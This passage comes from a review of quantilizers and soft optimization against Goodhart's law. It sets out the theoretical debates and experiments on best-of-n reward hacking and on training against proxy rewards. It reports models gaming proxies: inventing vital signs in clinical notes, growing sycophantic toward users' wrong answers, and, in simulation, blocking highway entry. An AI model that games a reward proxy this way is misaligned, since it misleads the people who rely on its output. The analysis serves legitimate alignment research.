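MIRI also reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. The cap of 1/q applies to each decision, so the factors multiply over several decisions. If a practice uses a quantilizer with q = 0.5 to choose its appointment plan each month, some sequences of twelve plans become 2¹² = 4,096 times as likely as if people chose them. If the harm comes from one such sequence, the expected harm can be 4,096 times as high.

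Taylor illustrates the difference with two games in which the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number, while people name numbers uniformly at random. If the agent draws from the top eighth in each game separately, it scores 1.875 in total on average, and the cost can be up to 64 times that of the base distribution. If it ranks pairs of numbers and draws from the top eighth of the pairs, it scores only 1.67 on average, but the cost can be at most 8 times that of the base distribution.

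The multiplication does no harm if the total cost is the sum of a separate cost for each decision, because each decision, and therefore the total, costs at most 1/q times as much as it would under the base distribution. But this assumption can be false in ways that are hard to foresee. Taylor imagines a program that buys or sells one share every minute, while another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1 and later runs the record as software. Any single trade is harmless, but a long enough sequence could encode a dangerous program.

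### Cutting off the top

The quantilizer sometimes draws the top-scoring option, which a maximizer would take. A natural suggestion is to exclude it, for example by drawing only from options between the 90th and 99th percentiles. It may seem even simpler to stop randomizing and always take the option at the 99th percentile.

Under Taylor's assumption, both changes make the guarantee worse. The first example gives the guarantees for the ten plans when k = 1.2. The second is a variation in which the designers trust the proxy less at the top, so the bad plan may have a cost of 40 if it is a10 and 12 otherwise.

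| Choice | Any plan may have a cost of 12 | a10 may have a cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| a6 to a10, 20% each (q = 0.5) | 5.6 | 0 |
| a5 to a9, 20% each | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| a5 to a9, 18.9% each, and a10, 5.7% | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| a9 every time | −3 | −3 |
| a10 every time | −2 | −30 |

In the first column, dropping a10 gives up the highest score without reducing the largest ratio, so the adversary can do as much damage with a5 as with a10. Always taking a9 is worse still, because it raises one plan's probability tenfold, as the maximizer does.

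In the second column, the quantilizer with q = 0.5 draws a10 too often. The best choice keeps a10 but draws it less than a third as often as the others. If there were no limit on the harm a10 could do, the best choice would drop it entirely and draw from a5 to a9. Both choices are still quantilizers in Taylor's sense, but their base distributions give a10 less weight or none. Arguing for cutting off the top options therefore means arguing that the original base distribution overstates how far the designers can trust the proxy for those options.

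Gillen reaches a similar conclusion. If the designers know a limit on the average distance between U and V, the best choice is always a quantilizer. Under the bound on the learned distribution, the best choice is often a quantilizer too, but in some simulated examples it cuts off the upper end because the estimates of value there are too noisy.

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) gets a different guarantee by limiting how many states can display a false reward. Suppose 100 states display a reward of at least 0.9, and at most 10 of them are false, with a true reward of 0 at worst. An agent that settles in one of the 100 at random gets an expected true reward of at least 0.81, while an agent that goes to the state with the highest displayed reward may get 0. The paper's general bound is weaker because an agent often cannot stay in one state and spends time traveling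 between good ones.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes a given correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the behavior of a reference policy, an approach taken from *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It finds the policy with the best worst case over all true rewards that have this correlation. That policy maximizes the proxy score minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. The penalty depends on the *chi-squared divergence*, the average squared difference between p(a)/γ(a) and 1.

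Suppose there is a single choice among ten plans, the correlation is 0.9, and the true values have the same average and spread as the scores. The best choice is then close to picking a6, a7, a8, a9 and a10 with probabilities of 4%, 12%, 20%, 28% and 36%, so the probability rises gradually with the score. This guarantees a true value of about 7.76, compared with at most about 7.62 for any quantilizer and 6.35 for the maximizer. The quantilizer's flat slice therefore comes from Taylor's assumption about the errors. Liu and colleagues allow errors in both directions, but fixing the correlation and the spread limits their size, so choices other than imitation also have a guarantee. There is still no guarantee for options that the reference policy never picks.

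Another commenter on Gillen's post generalizes the point, arguing that almost every way of restraining an optimizer is the best response to some worst-case problem, so a proof of optimality is little reason to choose one method over another. The commenter says the choice should depend on which problem resembles the one designers face, and Gillen agrees.

The suggestion to take one moderately high option every time makes sense if the designers know how the errors are distributed. In one example from *AISC team report soft optimization bayes and goodhart*, a 2023 follow-up to Gillen's post, the true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and the errors are normal with a standard deviation that varies at random from option to option. These errors are heavy-tailed, so an option with a very high score has an expected true value close to 0, the overall average. Options with scores only slightly above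 0 have a much higher expected true value, and the best rule is to take the option that maximizes expected true value, without randomizing. But this rule requires the right error distribution, and the report finds that an agent with a mistaken one can again choose options that it overrates.

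## What happens when the candidates are given probabilities

The worst-case guarantee does not account for how likely each candidate objective is, although designers often have some idea. A government might think that abolishing advance booking is much more likely to harm patients than hiring another doctor is. It could express such opinions as a prior and judge each choice by its average value over the candidates. The strongest objection to the defense of the quantilizer arises when designers use a prior in this way.

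### One average objective

Let w0 to w10 be the probabilities of the eleven candidates V0 to V10. The average value of plan a is

W(a) = w0 V0(a) + w1 V1(a) + … + w10 V10(a).

W gives each plan one fixed score, so the linearity proof applies to W as it did to U. For any prior, some single plan does at least as well under W as any lottery. Designers who accept that U is only a proxy therefore still have no reason to randomize.

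Icard gives a general condition for when randomizing can help. A measure of value is *convex* if a mixture is never worth more than the average of its parts, in which case randomizing is never strictly better. Expected value is convex because a mixture is worth exactly the average of its parts. The worst-case guarantee is not convex, since the quantilizer's 5.6 is higher than the guarantee of any plan it mixes. Two designers can agree on the value of every plan under every candidate and still disagree about randomizing if one averages over the candidates and the other looks at the worst.

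### Three priors

With equal probabilities of 1/11, the maximizer does better, as before. Every plan is equally likely to be the bad one, so each loses 12/11, or about 1.09, on average. W is therefore U minus a constant, and the designers choose exactly as they would if they trusted the proxy completely. The maximizer gets 8.91 and the quantilizer with q = 0.5 gets 6.91.

Now suppose the designers suspect only a10. They give V10 probability p and V0 probability 1 − p. The maximizer gets 10 − 12p, the quantilizer gets 8 − 2.4p, and a9 gets 9 whatever p is. The quantilizer beats the maximizer once p exceeds about 0.21, but it never beats a9, which is the best plan for any p above 1/12 (about 0.083). The Bayesian reply therefore supports choosing the plan with the highest W, which need not be the proxy's top option, so it does not defend the maximizer.

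For the third prior, let V6, V7, V8, V9 and V10 have probabilities of 0.033, 0.117, 0.200, 0.283 and 0.367. Higher-scoring plans are now more likely to be bad, by just enough to offset their higher scores. Plan a10 averages 10 − 12 × 0.367 = 5.6, and so do a6 through a9. The quantilizer draws from these plans, so it also averages 5.6 and does no better than any of them.

| Prior | Maximizer (a10) | Quantilizer, q = 0.5 | Best single plan |
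|---|---|---|---|
| 1/11 on each candidate | 8.91 | 6.91 | a10, 8.91 |
| 0.3 on V10, 0.7 on V0 | 6.4 | 7.28 | a9, 9 |
| 0.033 to 0.367 on V6 to V10 | 5.6 | 5.6 | a6 to a10, 5.6 each |

The tie in the last row is at 5.6, the same value the quantilizer guarantees. The two match because no choice averages more than 5.6 under the third prior. A choice's worst value cannot exceed its average, so no choice can guarantee more than 5.6. The lecture notes *Bayes Methods and Elementary Decision Theory* call such a prior *least favorable*, meaning the best achievable average is worse under it than under any other.

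The notes use urns to illustrate the difference between the two standards. Urn 1 holds 10 red, 20 blue and 70 green balls, and urn 2 holds 40 red, 40 blue and 20 green. Someone sees one ball and must guess which urn it came from, losing 10 for wrongly naming urn 2 and 6 for wrongly naming urn 1. If the urns are equally likely, the best rule is to name urn 1 only after a green ball, for an average loss of 2.1. But that rule loses 3 on average when the ball comes from urn 1. The rule with the best worst case also names urn 1 with probability 9/22 after a blue ball, and it loses 2.18 on average whichever urn the ball came from. Someone who thinks urn 1 has probability 6/11 is indifferent between the two guesses after a blue ball, so randomizing doesn't change their average loss.

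The designers with the third prior are in the same position. If they are sure of it, they may as well take a10 every time. If V10 really has a probability of 0.45, with the rest on V6 to V9, a10 averages only 4.6, while the quantilizer still averages 5.6. By Wald's theorem, some prior makes the quantilizer optimal, but its advantage is that its value does not depend on having the right prior.

### Caution without randomizing

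The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong has argued in several posts that averaging can supply the caution designers want. *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018) describes an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spend on 1,005 things that people might care about. People certainly care about five of them and also care about 100 of the other 1,000, but the agent does not know which 100. Returns diminish, so spending 200 on one thing raises it only to about 14.

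If the objective is the average level of the five known things, the agent spends 200 on each and ignores the rest. If it is the average level of all 105 things that matter, each unknown thing has a one in ten chance of counting, so the agent spends something on those too. It still neglects any that cost 40 times as much to raise. Armstrong then changes the objective to the lowest level among the 105, because human value may be fragile, meaning that losing one important thing can spoil the rest. If 40 of the unknown things are expensive, there is about a 99% chance that people care about at least one of them, so the agent raises all 1,005, including the expensive ones.

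This agent averages over every possible selection of 100 things rather than looking at the worst candidate, and the minimum is part of each candidate objective. Its caution comes from what the designers believe about human values, and it never needs to randomize. Armstrong told a reader that the model doesn't really deal with adversarial agents. The post also leaves open how designers would compile the list of things people might care about.

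Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, considers designers who misjudge their own uncertainty. A robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses 1 point per turn. The designers set a penalty of 100 points for running over a baby, so the robot avoids the baby but smashes the vases. They then add that people value about one in six kinds of object, and that the robot loses 10 points for crushing a valued one. The best route now takes nine turns and crushes two unknown objects, for an expected reward of −9 − 10 × 2/6 = −12.3.

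Suppose the right figure is one in three. The designers start at one in twelve. When the robot breaks things the designers turn out to value, they raise the figure to one in nine and then to one in six, where they stop. The robot can detect the pattern of underestimates and go straight to one in three, after which it risks crushing only one object. Armstrong concludes that if we account properly for all our uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all".

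In the comments, Wei Dai objected that an agent whose uncertainty never resolves would spend resources forever on values that people might hold but don't. Armstrong replied that this known loss can be worth accepting to avoid a likely failure. He also conceded that no Bayesian framework describes well how an AI system draws its own boundaries between acceptable and unacceptable worlds.

### When the prior is wrong

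In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Abram Demski of MIRI argues that an average of many roughly correct objectives is itself only roughly correct, so if optimizing one such objective is dangerous, optimizing the average is too. The average may withstand more optimization before it fails, but Demski sees this as a difference of degree.

The Bayesian argument usually assumes *realizability*, which means that the true value is among the candidates. The designers who suspect only a10 choose a9. If a9 is the bad plan, they get −3, while the quantilizer gets 5.6 and the maximizer gets 10. Weighing V0 against V10 more carefully would not help them, because V9 is not among their candidates. Demski thinks such omissions are realistic, because the world is far more complicated than any probability distribution that an agent inside it can use. There may not even be a single true utility function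 for the set to contain.

Armstrong replied in the comments that a procedure for constructing human preferences can define the true value, so a large enough set contains it by definition. Another commenter argued that the true value need not be in the set, provided that some candidate would veto every plan the true value would veto. But averaging gives no candidate a veto. Under the equal prior, the designers choose a10 even though it is worth −2 under V10.

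The quantilizer's guarantee also assumes a limit k on the average cost. If U overrates every plan from a6 to a10 by 12, the quantilizer gets −4. Demski's earlier post *Robustness as a path to AI alignment* argued that a prior over objectives only pushes the problem back to specifying the prior. One reader of that post doubted that specifying a class of adversaries is much easier than specifying a class of utility functions. This objection is fair when designers have no idea of k. When they do, they need to know much less than a prior requires, because they need to know how much harm people's ordinary choices do on average but not which choices do it.

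Demski also asks for *calibration*, which here means that options an agent values at 0.9 turn out to be worth 0.9 on average. If the options it values above 0.99 turn out to be worth only 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner lowers its estimates of them and switches to options it values at about 0.989. A Bayesian agent whose prior omits the truth can keep making the same mistake however many cases it sees. But a calibrated agent can correct only errors it meets often, and it has seen the most extreme options least.

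### Outvoting the true value

Even if the prior includes the true objective, the agent may choose an option that scores badly on it. Suppose every objective ranges from 0 to 1 and the true one has probability w. One option is worth 1 under the true objective and 0 under all the others, and a second option is worth the reverse. The first averages w and the second 1 − w, so the agent takes the second whenever w is below 1/2, and the true value is 0. Demski notes that this is a worst case, because candidates that all seem plausible will usually agree on much.

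Armstrong replies that the argument holds only if true value is roughly linear in resources. Suppose an agent thinks it equally likely that people want paperclips or staples, and it has enough metal to make 100 of either. If value is proportional to the number made, then 100 paperclips, 100 staples, and 50 of each all have an expected value of 50, so the agent has no reason to make both. A gadget that served as both would be worse if the agent had only enough metal to make 45. But if value is the square root of the number made, 100 paperclips have an expected value of 5 and 50 of each have 7.1, so the agent splits the metal.

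Demski prefers assumptions about how an agent learns its candidates to assumptions about resources. Demski also mentions an alternative to the average, in which the agent raises the value under each candidate to the power of that candidate's probability and multiplies the results. Making only paperclips would then score 0, because it leaves no staples. Under this rule, the agent never gives up all the value under one candidate to gain more under others, but it no longer maximizes expected utility, and Demski expects the rule to have other problems.

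A commenter argued that an uncertain agent would ask before acting, since an answer is very useful when some plausible candidate gives a plan a very low score. Demski answered that questions have diminishing returns. Eventually the agent can't tell the remaining candidates apart, and it then optimizes their average as hard as it can. People's judgments of familiar plans shaped all of these candidates, so their scores are similar for familiar plans but differ for strange ones. The plan with the highest average may therefore be a strange one with extremely high scores from most candidates and terrible scores from a few. A quantilizer with a base distribution of familiar plans is likely to choose a familiar plan.

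### Averages, minimums and landmines

Armstrong returned to the question in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), arguing that any good reason for looking at the worst candidate is also information that designers can put into the prior. He said they should ask how bad the feared problem would be and how much they would give up to avoid it, then adjust the average accordingly.

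The post's main example has a trillion trillion variables. Exactly one is necessary, meaning that everything else loses its value if that variable goes negative, and nobody knows which one it is. An agent that averages over the possibilities will let one variable go negative for a large enough gain elsewhere. An agent that maximizes the minimum treats every variable as if it were the necessary one and refuses any such trade. If a variable is already negative, this agent will give up almost everything else for a tiny chance of making it positive again.

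The same drop in average value occurs on a smaller scale with the ten plans. If each plan has a one in a thousand chance of being the bad one, a10 averages 9.988 and the quantilizer averages 7.988. The designers would be giving up 2 points to protect themselves against a 0.1% chance of losing 12.

Armstrong says that the argument is not fully proven. Armstrong also finds that mistakes about probabilities tend to do little harm, while leaving out a variable, or misjudging whether it is necessary, can be disastrous. For example, the designers who suspect only a10 make the same choice for every p above 0.083, but they can lose 12 points by omitting V9. Demski agrees that omissions are dangerous.

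A commenter on *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* objects that an opponent may have chosen the unknown facts. In the commenter's example, a vehicle has to get from A to B, and every path crosses places that could be mined. The opponent has a limited number of mines, some of them duds, and places them to maximize the chance of an explosion. The commenter proposes that a driver who cannot predict the placement use game theory to find the worst distribution of mines and the best random choice of path against it. This looks much more like maximizing a minimum than like averaging.

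An opponent places one mine on one of two roads, and the mine has an 80% chance of working. If the opponent knows how the driver chooses, a driver who always takes the left road has an 80% chance of an explosion, while one who tosses a coin has a 40% chance. But a driver who gives each road a fixed 50% chance of being mined calculates 40% for both rules and sees no benefit in tossing a coin.

The mistake is to treat the mine's position as independent of the driver's rule. Icard points out that an opponent need not observe the rule. If the opponent is good at predicting the driver, the driver's inclination to go left is evidence that the mine is on the left. A Bayesian driver can include this dependence by assigning probabilities to the opponent's responses to each rule, and will then toss the coin. In that sense Armstrong is right that the reason for randomizing can go into the model. But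 a plan's value then depends on the rule that selected it, so W no longer gives each plan one fixed score, and the linearity proof does not apply.

Whether this matters for a proxy depends on whether anything responds to the rule. If the government always adopts the plan with the highest target figure, practices have a reason to inflate the figures of the plan they want. Demski suggests that an adversary could also arise inside an AI system, if its search for solutions produces a process that optimizes for something else. But if the errors in U are fixed before anyone chooses a rule, there is no adversary. Demski grants that quantilization does not need one, and that imagining an adversary is a convenient way to describe doing well whatever the truth turns out to be. Designers then have to choose between that assurance and a higher average under a prior they only partly trust.

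### Maximizing with imperfect beliefs

A team at AI Safety Camp (AISC), a research program, examined an agent with ideal beliefs and one without them. According to the *AISC team report*, maximizing a proxy leads to disappointment even if the proxy is right on average for every option, because the option with the top score tends to be one whose score is too high.

For example, suppose two plans are each equally likely to be worth 4 or 6, and each plan's proxy score is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. A score of 7 means the plan is worth 6, a score of 3 means it is worth 4, and a score of 5 leaves both values equally likely. The higher of the two scores averages 5.75, but the plan with that score is worth only 5.375 on average. An agent that knows the odds replaces scores of 7, 5 and 3 with estimates of 6, 5 and 4. Its estimate for the plan it picks also averages 5.375, matching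 the plan's true average value. Here, using the estimates doesn't change which plan the agent picks.

In other cases, giving the candidates probabilities changes the choice. In an example the report calls "Goodhart's rollercoaster", true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1. A plan that scores 0.4 is probably worth about 0.4, but one that scores 0.6 is probably worth about −0.4, with an error of about 1. As the score increases, expected true value rises, drops and rises again. An agent that knows the error distribution can find the scores where expected true value peaks.

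The *AISC team report* concludes that maximizing expected value is optimal for an agent with ideal beliefs, but that real agents won't have them, because priors are hard to specify and the calculations are often infeasible. An agent that maximizes its estimated average is optimizing a proxy for the ideal average, so Goodhart's law applies to the estimate too. The team doubts that adding beliefs about the agent's beliefs would help, because the original beliefs should already include everything the agent knows. The team also says it is confused about what makes a prior "correct".

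Designers can also partly trust a prior. Suppose they give a weight of 5/6 to a choice's average under the equal prior and 1/6 to its worst-case guarantee. The maximizer then scores 5/6 × 8.91 − 1/6 × 2 = 7.09. The quantilizer with q = 0.2, which draws a9 or a10 at even odds, scores 5/6 × 8.41 + 1/6 × 3.5 = 7.59, more than any single plan. Some randomized choice beats a10 whenever the weight on the guarantee exceeds 1/12. A strict Bayesian would reject this rule because "assume the worst" is not a probability, but under the rule the disagreement is about how much weight the worst case deserves.

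Gillen's derivation of soft optimization (methods that limit how hard an agent optimizes) replaces this guess with the measured error of the learned model of value. The model's error on a policy can be expressed as the logarithm of the highest probability density the model gives to any value of that policy, divided by the density it gives to the actual value. The error is 0 if the model gave the actual value its highest density, and large if it gave the actual value a tiny fraction of that density.

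This error is never negative, so it can take the place of the cost in Taylor's proof. If it averages at most 0.5 over the base distribution, it averages at most 1 for an agent with q = 0.5, so the density at the actual value is at least 37% of the highest density, as a geometric average. With q = 0.1 the limit on the average error is 5, and the guaranteed percentage falls below 1%. Optimizing harder therefore leaves many more true value functions possible, including worse ones, and Gillen's agent guards against the worst of them.

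This agent uses probabilities but does not maximize an average, so the linearity proof does not rule out randomizing. Gillen justifies using the worst case by arguing that an agent that takes the policy with the highest expected value has searched for the largest upward error in its estimates. The AISC calculation shows that this is wrong for ideal beliefs, because the estimates already allow for the search. The argument is good when the model has flaws that the prior leaves out.

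A footnote in Gillen's later post *Detect Goodhart and shut down* compares quantilizers to regularization, which keeps a machine-learning model from fitting its training data too closely. It adds that quantilizers can sometimes be viewed as maximizing actual expected utility, after accounting for errors in the stated utility function. With a single prior over those errors, this is possible only if every option the quantilizer might draw ties for the highest average. In the ten-plan example, moving one percentage point of probability from V6 to V10 in the third prior breaks the tie, and a6 then averages 5.72 against the quantilizer's 5.6.

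## Experiments that measure both proxy and true value

Testing whether harder optimization of a proxy lowers true value requires a second score that stands in for V and that the optimizer never uses. This score is usually too slow or expensive to serve as the objective, such as a check that an answer is correct or the verdict of a larger model. The experimenter optimizes the proxy increasingly hard and tracks the second score. The hardest optimizer can do worse than a softer one but still better than no optimization, so a good experiment compares it with both.

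### Picking the best of n answers

Most recent experiments use language models and best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, a *reward model* (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. A larger n means stronger optimization for the reward model's score.

Best-of-n, like a quantilizer, limits how much more likely any answer can become. The chosen answer must be among the n that the model wrote, so its probability can be at most n times what it is in the model's ordinary output. Best-of-16 therefore has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/16. Its answer is on average at the 94th percentile of proxy scores, compared with the 97th for the quantilizer. Best-of-n becomes a maximizer only as n grows without limit.

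Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. In the first, a small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one prompt, and a reward model supplied the proxy score. The researchers set the true score equal to the proxy score, except among the highest-scoring responses, where they made it fall as the proxy score rose. As n grew, the average true score of best-of-n rose and then fell. If the proxy is unreliable for the top-scoring 5% of responses, best-of-10 returns one of them 40% of the time and best-of-50 does so 92% of the time. Because the researchers built in the decline, the experiment does not measure how common such proxies are.

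In their second experiment, the proxy's errors arose from training instead of being fixed in advance. A reward model trained on human preferences provided the true score and labeled pairs of responses. The researchers trained much smaller reward models as proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of these pairs, sometimes flipping a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the average true score peaked at a moderate n and then fell. For a proxy that disagreed with the true score throughout, the best policy was to return an ordinary response without selection.

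Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used correctness as the true value. A language model with 3 billion parameters answered questions from three benchmarks, with n up to 512. They also tried a penalty on the scores of unfamiliar answers. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical answers, and the penalty grows with its prediction error on a new answer.

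| Benchmark | Reward model, best accuracy at any n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The hardest optimizer did worse than a softer one on all three benchmarks, and on BigBench-Hard its accuracy was a tenth of the peak. In one case the reward model ranked a long, step-by-step but wrong solution to a laundry problem first among 1,000 answers, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. On the two harder benchmarks, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked better than combining familiarity with the reward model.

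### How often the largest n loses

These declines do not always occur. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model. They used 32 answers per prompt and took correctness as the true value. The tasks covered mathematics, science questions, general knowledge, instruction following and programming.

They found clear declines in four combinations, all in programming. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at n = 2 and was 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32. With three others, accuracy fell from the start, by 7.6, 16.5 and 17.1 points, so choosing the highest-scoring of 32 answers did worse than returning one at random. One of those three had 340 billion parameters, so size alone did not prevent the decline.

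In a separate test, Gui and colleagues generated 256 answers to each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500 and scored them with four reward models. When the reward models saw both the question and the answer, no decline in accuracy was statistically clear. One of them failed on MATH-500 when it saw only the answers, with accuracy peaking at n = 4 and falling 6 points by n = 256. The decline mostly disappeared when they masked the question but kept its place in the conversation, so the missing question does not fully explain the failure. They suspect that the changed chat format contributed.

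Yu and colleagues found a large loss on GSM8K, and Gui and colleagues found none. They used different language models and reward models, and Yu and colleagues also searched twice as many answers. Some of Yu and colleagues' reward models had only about a billion parameters, while Gui and colleagues' included models with 4 and 8 billion. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

Such a test can miss reward model errors that would show up in a larger search. Suppose a reward model is accurate except on the 0.1% of answers it scores highest, which are actually bad. Best-of-32 returns one of these answers about 3% of the time, which an experimenter might easily miss, while best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. Gui and colleagues therefore warn against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the largest n tested.

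The average true score under best-of-n can also fall and then rise again as n grows. Gui and colleagues prove that the curve of average true score against n can have no more turning points than the curve of true value against proxy rank. Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem that it has at most one turning point for any bounded true score, which is too strong. Suppose answers in the bottom half by proxy score are worth 0.2 on average, those from the 50th to the 90th percentile 0.6, those from there to the 99.9th percentile 0, and the top 0.1% 0.8. Best-of-n then averages 0.34 at n = 1, 0.39 at n = 3, 0.04 at n = 50 and 0.79 at n = 5,000, so the curve turns twice.

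*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) collected 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model and scored them with several leading reward models. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more, which can make very high scores misleading. For example, suppose scores are normally distributed, correct answers average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and an equal number of incorrect answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. An answer that scores 2 is then about twice as likely to be correct as incorrect, but one that scores 5 is almost eight times as likely to be incorrect as correct.

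Gui and colleagues reproduced this effect in a simulation where they knew the true values. The proxy's errors were normally distributed, with a wider spread for worse options. In four of six settings, the true value of best-of-n peaked and had clearly fallen by n = 512. In the worst case, it fell below the value of a random choice. In one of these four settings, the proxy ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

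### Randomizing or simply optimizing less

When a smaller n beats a larger one, the designers have optimized less but have not randomized, because they still choose the top-scoring of their n answers. To test randomizing, an experimenter has to compare that method with a rule that sometimes chooses a lower-scoring answer.

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns one, choosing each with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). At λ = 0 every drawn answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-n. For three answers that score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, setting λ = 10 gives probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%. A quantilizer instead keeps the language model's relative probabilities among the answers in its top slice.

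In the first experiment by Khalaf and colleagues, with the unreliable region limited to the top 5%, soft best-of-n with the best λ had an average true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n from around n = 50. In the second, it could match the true score that ordinary best-of-n reaches at the best n, and its score did not decline at larger n. Soft selection therefore made it less important to limit n but did not improve on the best result. Choosing the best λ or n required samples of the true score. Khalaf and colleagues propose collecting these once, for example from a more expensive reward model, and then fixing the setting.

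Gui and colleagues directly compared randomizing against using a smaller n. For each combination, they used half the data to estimate the true value of the top-scoring eighth of answers. If that value was below average, they chose a smaller n, and they tested this cap on the other half. To randomize, they used a version of soft best-of-n based on ranks instead of scores.

| Gain in accuracy over best-of-32 | Smaller n where the check fails | Soft best-of-n |
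|---|---|---|
| All 65 combinations | 0.85 points | 0.68 points |
| Six combinations with an unreliable top eighth | 9.24 points | 9.16 points |

The two rules performed almost equally well, with differences within the margin of error. The designers could therefore do as well by searching less as by randomizing, at least where they had labeled data to determine when to search less.

The gains are concentrated in six of the 65 combinations. These six have an average gain of 9.24 points, which contributes 0.85 points to the average over all 65 and accounts for the entire gain from the cap. They also contribute 0.85 points for soft best-of-n, but its overall gain is only 0.68, so it must have scored about 0.18 points below best-of-32 on average over the other 59. Soft best-of-n won on average, but neither rule dominates the other across the 65 combinations.

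The penalty in the experiments by Yu and colleagues also involves no randomizing. It lowers scores that are likely to be wrong, to try to improve the proxy, and the system then takes the answer with the highest adjusted score.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) is the closest recent work to a quantilizer for language models. Sriraman and Block analyze a rule that draws at random from the top 1/M of answers by proxy score, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. With M = 16, for example, the system could draw 160 answers and return one of the top 10 at random. They measure success by the *win rate*, the probability that the chosen answer is truly better than a fresh answer from the language model, with ties counting half. They prove that, with M fixed, the bound on how far this rule can fall short does not get worse as the number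 of answers grows, whereas the corresponding bound for best-of-n does.

Sriraman and Block ran no experiments. They prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal for the win rate up to a logarithmic factor, and expect it to remain the usual method where designers do not need to be able to increase n safely. They report that in earlier experiments by other researchers, well-tuned best-of-n mostly outperformed a more complicated sampler that penalized departures from the language model's ordinary output.

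### Training against the proxy

Choosing among finished answers does not change the language model. Developers also train models to produce answers that score well, and this training can make rare behavior common.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, trained a language model to write clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. The proxy was a second language model that scored each note for completeness. Its instructions rewarded notes that recorded vital signs such as blood pressure, so it also rewarded notes with invented ones. A more capable model, GPT-5.6 Terra, provided the true score by rating each note's acceptability from 0 to 1 and flagging invented findings.

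Before training, the researchers had eight notes labeled and used them to revise the judge's instructions. In one version of the experiment, these were ordinary notes from the untrained model. Training against the revised judge raised the completeness scores, but after 128 updates, 19.8% of notes contained three or more invented vital signs, up from 1.6%. The true score fell from 0.651 for the untrained model to 0.563.

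In the other version, the eight notes came from a distribution that favored outputs a model might learn to produce under training. The revised judge detected the problem. The share of notes with three or more invented vital signs fell to 1.0%, and the true score was 0.658, slightly above the starting point. Both versions used the same amount of training, so the improvement came from correcting the proxy.

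A language model also produces the reference score in this experiment, because physicians could not have reviewed thousands of notes. The researchers acknowledge this limitation. If GPT-5.6 Terra overlooks some kind of bad note, the experiment counts those notes as good.

The same researchers ran a second test in which the true value was clearer. A user expressed belief in a wrong answer to a trivia question, and a language model then had to choose between that answer and the correct one. The proxy rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers multiplied the probability of each answer by e^(4 × proxy score) and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1, which is the standard mathematical idealization of training with a penalty for departing from the original model. This raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%.

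The optimized model lost a great deal of true value even though it picked its answers at random. A quantilizer with q = 0.5, applied to each question, can at most double the probability of a wrong answer, so its error rate could not have exceeded 6.2%. Randomizing without a suitable cap on how much an answer's probability can increase does not limit the error rate in this way.

*Correlated Proxies* reports experiments in four environments and on language models. In each, the researchers began with a *base policy*, such as a model of how people drive, and confirmed that proxy and true reward were correlated under it. They then trained one agent to maximize the proxy and others to maximize the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the base policy.

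- In a traffic simulator, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was low total commuting time. The maximizing agent kept cars from entering the highway, so the traffic already on it moved faster while others waited indefinitely.
- In a simulated pandemic, the agent set the level of lockdown, and the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In a simulator of patients with diabetes, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin, and the true reward measured health.
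- In a small grid world, a robot watered tomatoes. The proxy also paid it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared to be watered.
- For the language model, a small reward model supplied the proxy and a larger one the true reward.

The results are medians over five runs, and higher is better. The scales differ between rows.

| Environment | Base policy | Maximizing the proxy | Best penalty | Training on true reward |
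|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.24 | −2.65 |
| Diabetes (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | not run |

In all five environments, the agent that maximized the proxy achieved lower true value than the base policy, which is worse than only losing to a softer optimizer. The researchers chose three of the environments because earlier work had found reward hacking in them, so these results do not estimate how often proxies fail in general.

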